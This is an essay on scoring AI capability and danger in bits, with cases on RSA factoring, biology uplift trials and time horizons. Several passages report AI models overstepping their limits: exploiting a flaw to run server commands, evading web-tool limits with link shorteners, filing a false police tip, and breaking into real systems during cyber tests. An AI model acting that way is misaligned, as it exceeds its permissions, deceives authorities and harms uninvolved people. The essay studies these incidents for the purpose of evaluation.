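RSA is an encryption method in which each public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read messages meant for the key's owner. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor one with 896 binary digits on September 19, 2026, and published both primes in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that this was the second record in 16 days. Eric Lu had set the first on September 3 by factoring a number with 862 binary digits. Gudipati (2026) notes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* that Lu's record was the first since February 2020.

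The primes that Weis found have 135 decimal digits each. At that size about one number in 310 is prime, so there are about 2.9 × 10¹³² primes of that length. Two of them divide RSA-896, so a random one succeeds with probability

2 / (2.9 × 10¹³²) ≈ 2⁻⁴³⁹

The factoring therefore scores 439 bits. If the guesser also knew that both primes have 448 binary digits, there would be fewer candidates and the score would be 438 bits.

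The next table compares this with other RSA numbers. The last column uses the standard formula for the number field sieve, the fastest known method on ordinary computers.

| Number | Binary digits | Bits against a random prime | Relative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250, factored in 2020 | 829 | 406 | 1 |
| RSA-260, factored in September 2026 | 862 | 422 | 2.6 |
| RSA-896, factored in September 2026 | 896 | 439 | 7 |
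| RSA-2048, not yet factored | 2,048 | about 1,010 | 230 billion |

The bits rank the four numbers correctly by difficulty, but they greatly exaggerate the differences. Going from the 2020 record to RSA-896 adds 33 bits but multiplies the work by only about seven, which is less than three doublings. Going from RSA-896 to RSA-2048, which has the key size that is now standard, adds about 570 bits. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that monitors attacks on RSA, estimates that this multiplies the work by 35 billion, which is 35 doublings.

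The scores grow so much faster than the work because the sieve uses arithmetic that random guessing does not. *New RSA number factored* puts the security level of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, meaning breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ keys of a simpler cipher. Guessing primes at random would take about 2⁴²² tries.

The score is good evidence against blind guessing. Before Lu explained the method, Scientific American presumed that it sampled primes at random until one divided RSA-260. A computer that tested a trillion primes a second for the age of the universe would test about 10³⁰ of them, but it would need to test about 10¹²⁷ to find a factor.

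The score doesn't depend on who did the factoring or how much computation it took. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the 2020 record took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, after Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. That works out to roughly 1,100 chips running at once. A team that factored RSA-896 without AI would also have scored 439 bits, and so would someone who copied one of the primes from Weis's page.

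To measure Claude's contribution, the baseline would have to be Weis working with the same chips and software but without Claude. Nobody knows how likely Weis would have been to finish in the same time, but if the chance was even, Claude added 1 bit.

The danger also depends on what the factored number protects, which the calculation leaves out. RSA-896 was a puzzle, so factoring it exposed no one's messages. Factoring an 896-bit key in use at a hospital would give the same 439 bits. *Is RSA broken?* describes the 2026 records as "faster engineering, not a math break", which seems right, but faster engineering can matter a great deal to anyone still using a short key. Ivezic reports that Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organizations that own large numbers of graphics chips.

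### Uplift in bits

Biosecurity researchers usually ask how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do. The baseline is then a person without the system, and uplift in bits is

uplift = log₂ (success rate with AI / success rate without AI)

The AI's contribution is the improbability of success without AI minus the improbability of success with AI, both measured in bits. Completing a laboratory procedure by moving bottles around at random would be improbable by hundreds of bits, but those bits don't count toward the difference because people in both groups know better than to work at random.

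A randomized trial measures this baseline, so there is no need to guess what would have happened without the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone over eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

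The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet finished all three, as did four of the 77 with AI. The improbability of success was 3.9 bits without AI and 4.3 bits with it.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Uplift in bits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | −0.34 | −2.06 to 1.39 |
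| Core tasks, estimated from all five tasks together | | | 0.40 | −0.54 to 1.23 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated the same way | | | 0.51 | −0.43 to 1.39 |
| Growing cells, observed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.32 | |
| Core tasks, as assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% | 1.10 | |
| Core tasks, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% | 1.17 | |

The observed uplift is slightly negative, but with only nine successes it could easily have been positive. The interval runs from AI making success four times less likely to making it 2.6 times more likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here would be 0.9 bits. Their estimates from all five tasks are more informative and suggest a small benefit, probably no more than 1.4 bits. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves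 less weight than a planned one.

Counting only completed tasks also misses some of the models' effects. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models are now well over a year old, so the trial is a baseline for later comparisons but provides little evidence about current systems. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

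Bits track danger better when measured against a human baseline than against a random one, but this uplift can still rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one AI system raises the success rate at a very hard task from 1 in 10,000 to 16 in 10,000, and another raises the rate at an easier task from 30% to 60%. The first provides 4 bits of uplift and the second provides 1. If 10,000 people try each task, the first system adds 15 successes and the second adds 3,000. If each success does equal harm, the system with less uplift is 200 times as dangerous.

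Uplift can also take the form of speed. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which METR, an organization that tests AI systems, randomly assigned researchers one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The base-2 logarithm of 1.8 is 0.85, but this counts halvings of time, so it can't be added to bits that count halvings of probability. The study also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one adds to a person working alone.

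### Harm from easy actions

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on things its models had done without permission. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

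Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form. The model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which described the homicide and included the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which claimed that its sender had seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. The police said that the tip ended up as spam and never went to investigators.

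Filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that has one. If a model would do it on one in four such pages, the tip was a 2-bit event. The same model would have written the same kind of message just as often on a copy of the page inside a closed test server, so that message would also count as 2 bits, even though it would have affected no one.

In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Going out of scope in this way is a 2.3-bit event when the model's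 own behavior is the baseline.

For unwanted behavior measured this way, fewer bits mean that the behavior happens more often, so a lower number indicates more danger.

The measured improbability also depends on which runs the analyst counts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where it thought internet access was possible, a rate equivalent to 15.5 bits. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three, plus one it already knew of, which is a rate equivalent to 26.8 bits. The behavior looks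 2,500 times rarer in the larger set, mainly because most of those transcripts offered far less opportunity for it.

All these cases required a connection to systems outside the test, and Anthropic responded to the October findings by switching off live internet access in its internal evaluations. That removes much of the danger without making the models less capable. But the connection wasn't the only cause. Two of the four kinds of action in the October report involved getting around a restriction, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also lists motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as causes. A cautious model with the same access might have stopped, but a score for how well a system completes its task doesn't measure access or caution.

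### One coin and a Dyson sphere

The same gap allows an extreme counterexample. Suppose an AI cares only that a particular fair coin doesn't land heads. It could turn the coin to tails and stop, or it could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and use the energy to guard the coin forever. Either plan scores 1 bit of optimization power, because the coin would have shown tails half the time anyway.

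The AI can't score more than 1 bit, because the baseline already gives its preferred outcome a probability of one half. Measured by KL(results‖baseline), an AI that keeps the coin on tails with 99% reliability scores 0.92 bits, so building the Dyson sphere to make tails more certain could add at most 0.08 bits. An AI that wanted as much certainty as possible might still build it, and the score wouldn't reflect the harm to the people who lost their sunlight.

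Garrabrant's measure doesn't help, because it counts only the smallest change that would work equally well and ignores everything else the AI did. The KL divergence for the whole Solar System would be enormous, but it would also be enormous if the AI had used the same energy to cure diseases.

An analyst could instead rank outcomes by how much of the Sun's energy the AI controls. The Dyson sphere would then score very highly, and turning the coin would score almost nothing. But this ranking is unrelated to the AI's goals, and the analyst would have to think of it before knowing which side effect to look for. The coin example shows that an AI with a low score can still be very capable, just as the fool with the bank password showed that getting a high score doesn't require much ability.

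### Choosing a harmful task

The best defense of the measures is that nobody has to use the AI's own preferences. Evaluators can choose a harmful task, such as breaking into a fixed set of test networks, and give every system the same tools and the same baseline. If the baseline succeeds with probability p₀ and a system with probability p, then

bits gained = log₂ (p / p₀)

Because p₀ is the same for every system, a system with more bits always has a higher success rate, so within that task the measure ranks systems by how well they could do the harmful thing. The counterexamples above all change the task or the baseline, or involve harm that the chosen task doesn't include.

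This defense seems right but limited, because the plain success rates p would rank the systems in the same order. The logarithm mainly makes very small rates easier to compare.

Ranking systems also doesn't show how much more dangerous one is than another. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on AI benchmarks, argues that scores can usually show which model is better but not by how much. For a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, any success would be transformative, and a higher success rate would add little. Similarly, if retrying is easy and failures go unnoticed, a system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may be nearly as dangerous as one that always succeeds. It is far less dangerous if the first failure leads to an arrest.

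Comparing systems across several harmful tasks raises the problem of utilities again. If one system gains 6 bits at hacking and 2 at biology, and another gains 2 at hacking and 6 at biology, which is more dangerous depends on how bad success at each task would be, and bits don't measure that.

### What evaluators use instead

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also uses a human baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run the AI on the same tasks. They fit a curve of the AI's success rate against the logarithm of human time and find where it crosses 50%.

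Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

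Equal steps in time horizon or in bits needn't be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

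Performance on tests may also differ from performance at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with horizons based on real use inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap of about five doublings is larger than most of the differences between models that people use the charts to discuss.

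A time horizon is easier to interpret than a number of bits, since most people can picture a day's work, but it doesn't measure harm any better. A model that can do a week of accounting has a long horizon without necessarily being dangerous, while the false police tip could have caused harm and would have taken a person about a minute.

AI developers' capability thresholds are instead based on harm. Each threshold specifies a dangerous ability, such as automating AI research, and a developer that finds the ability in a model is supposed to add stronger safeguards. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR described this judgment as uncertain and based it partly on information from Anthropic.

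As with functional information, setting a threshold means naming a task and a level of performance. The evaluator then checks whether a system reaches that level, without calculating how improbable this would be under a baseline. The result can guide a decision even when no one could estimate that probability, but it doesn't rank two models on the same side of the threshold. Some assessments also consider what a model has access to. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic analyzes the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organization might use it to tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Under that approach, giving the same model more permissions can raise the assessed risk even if its test scores stay the same.
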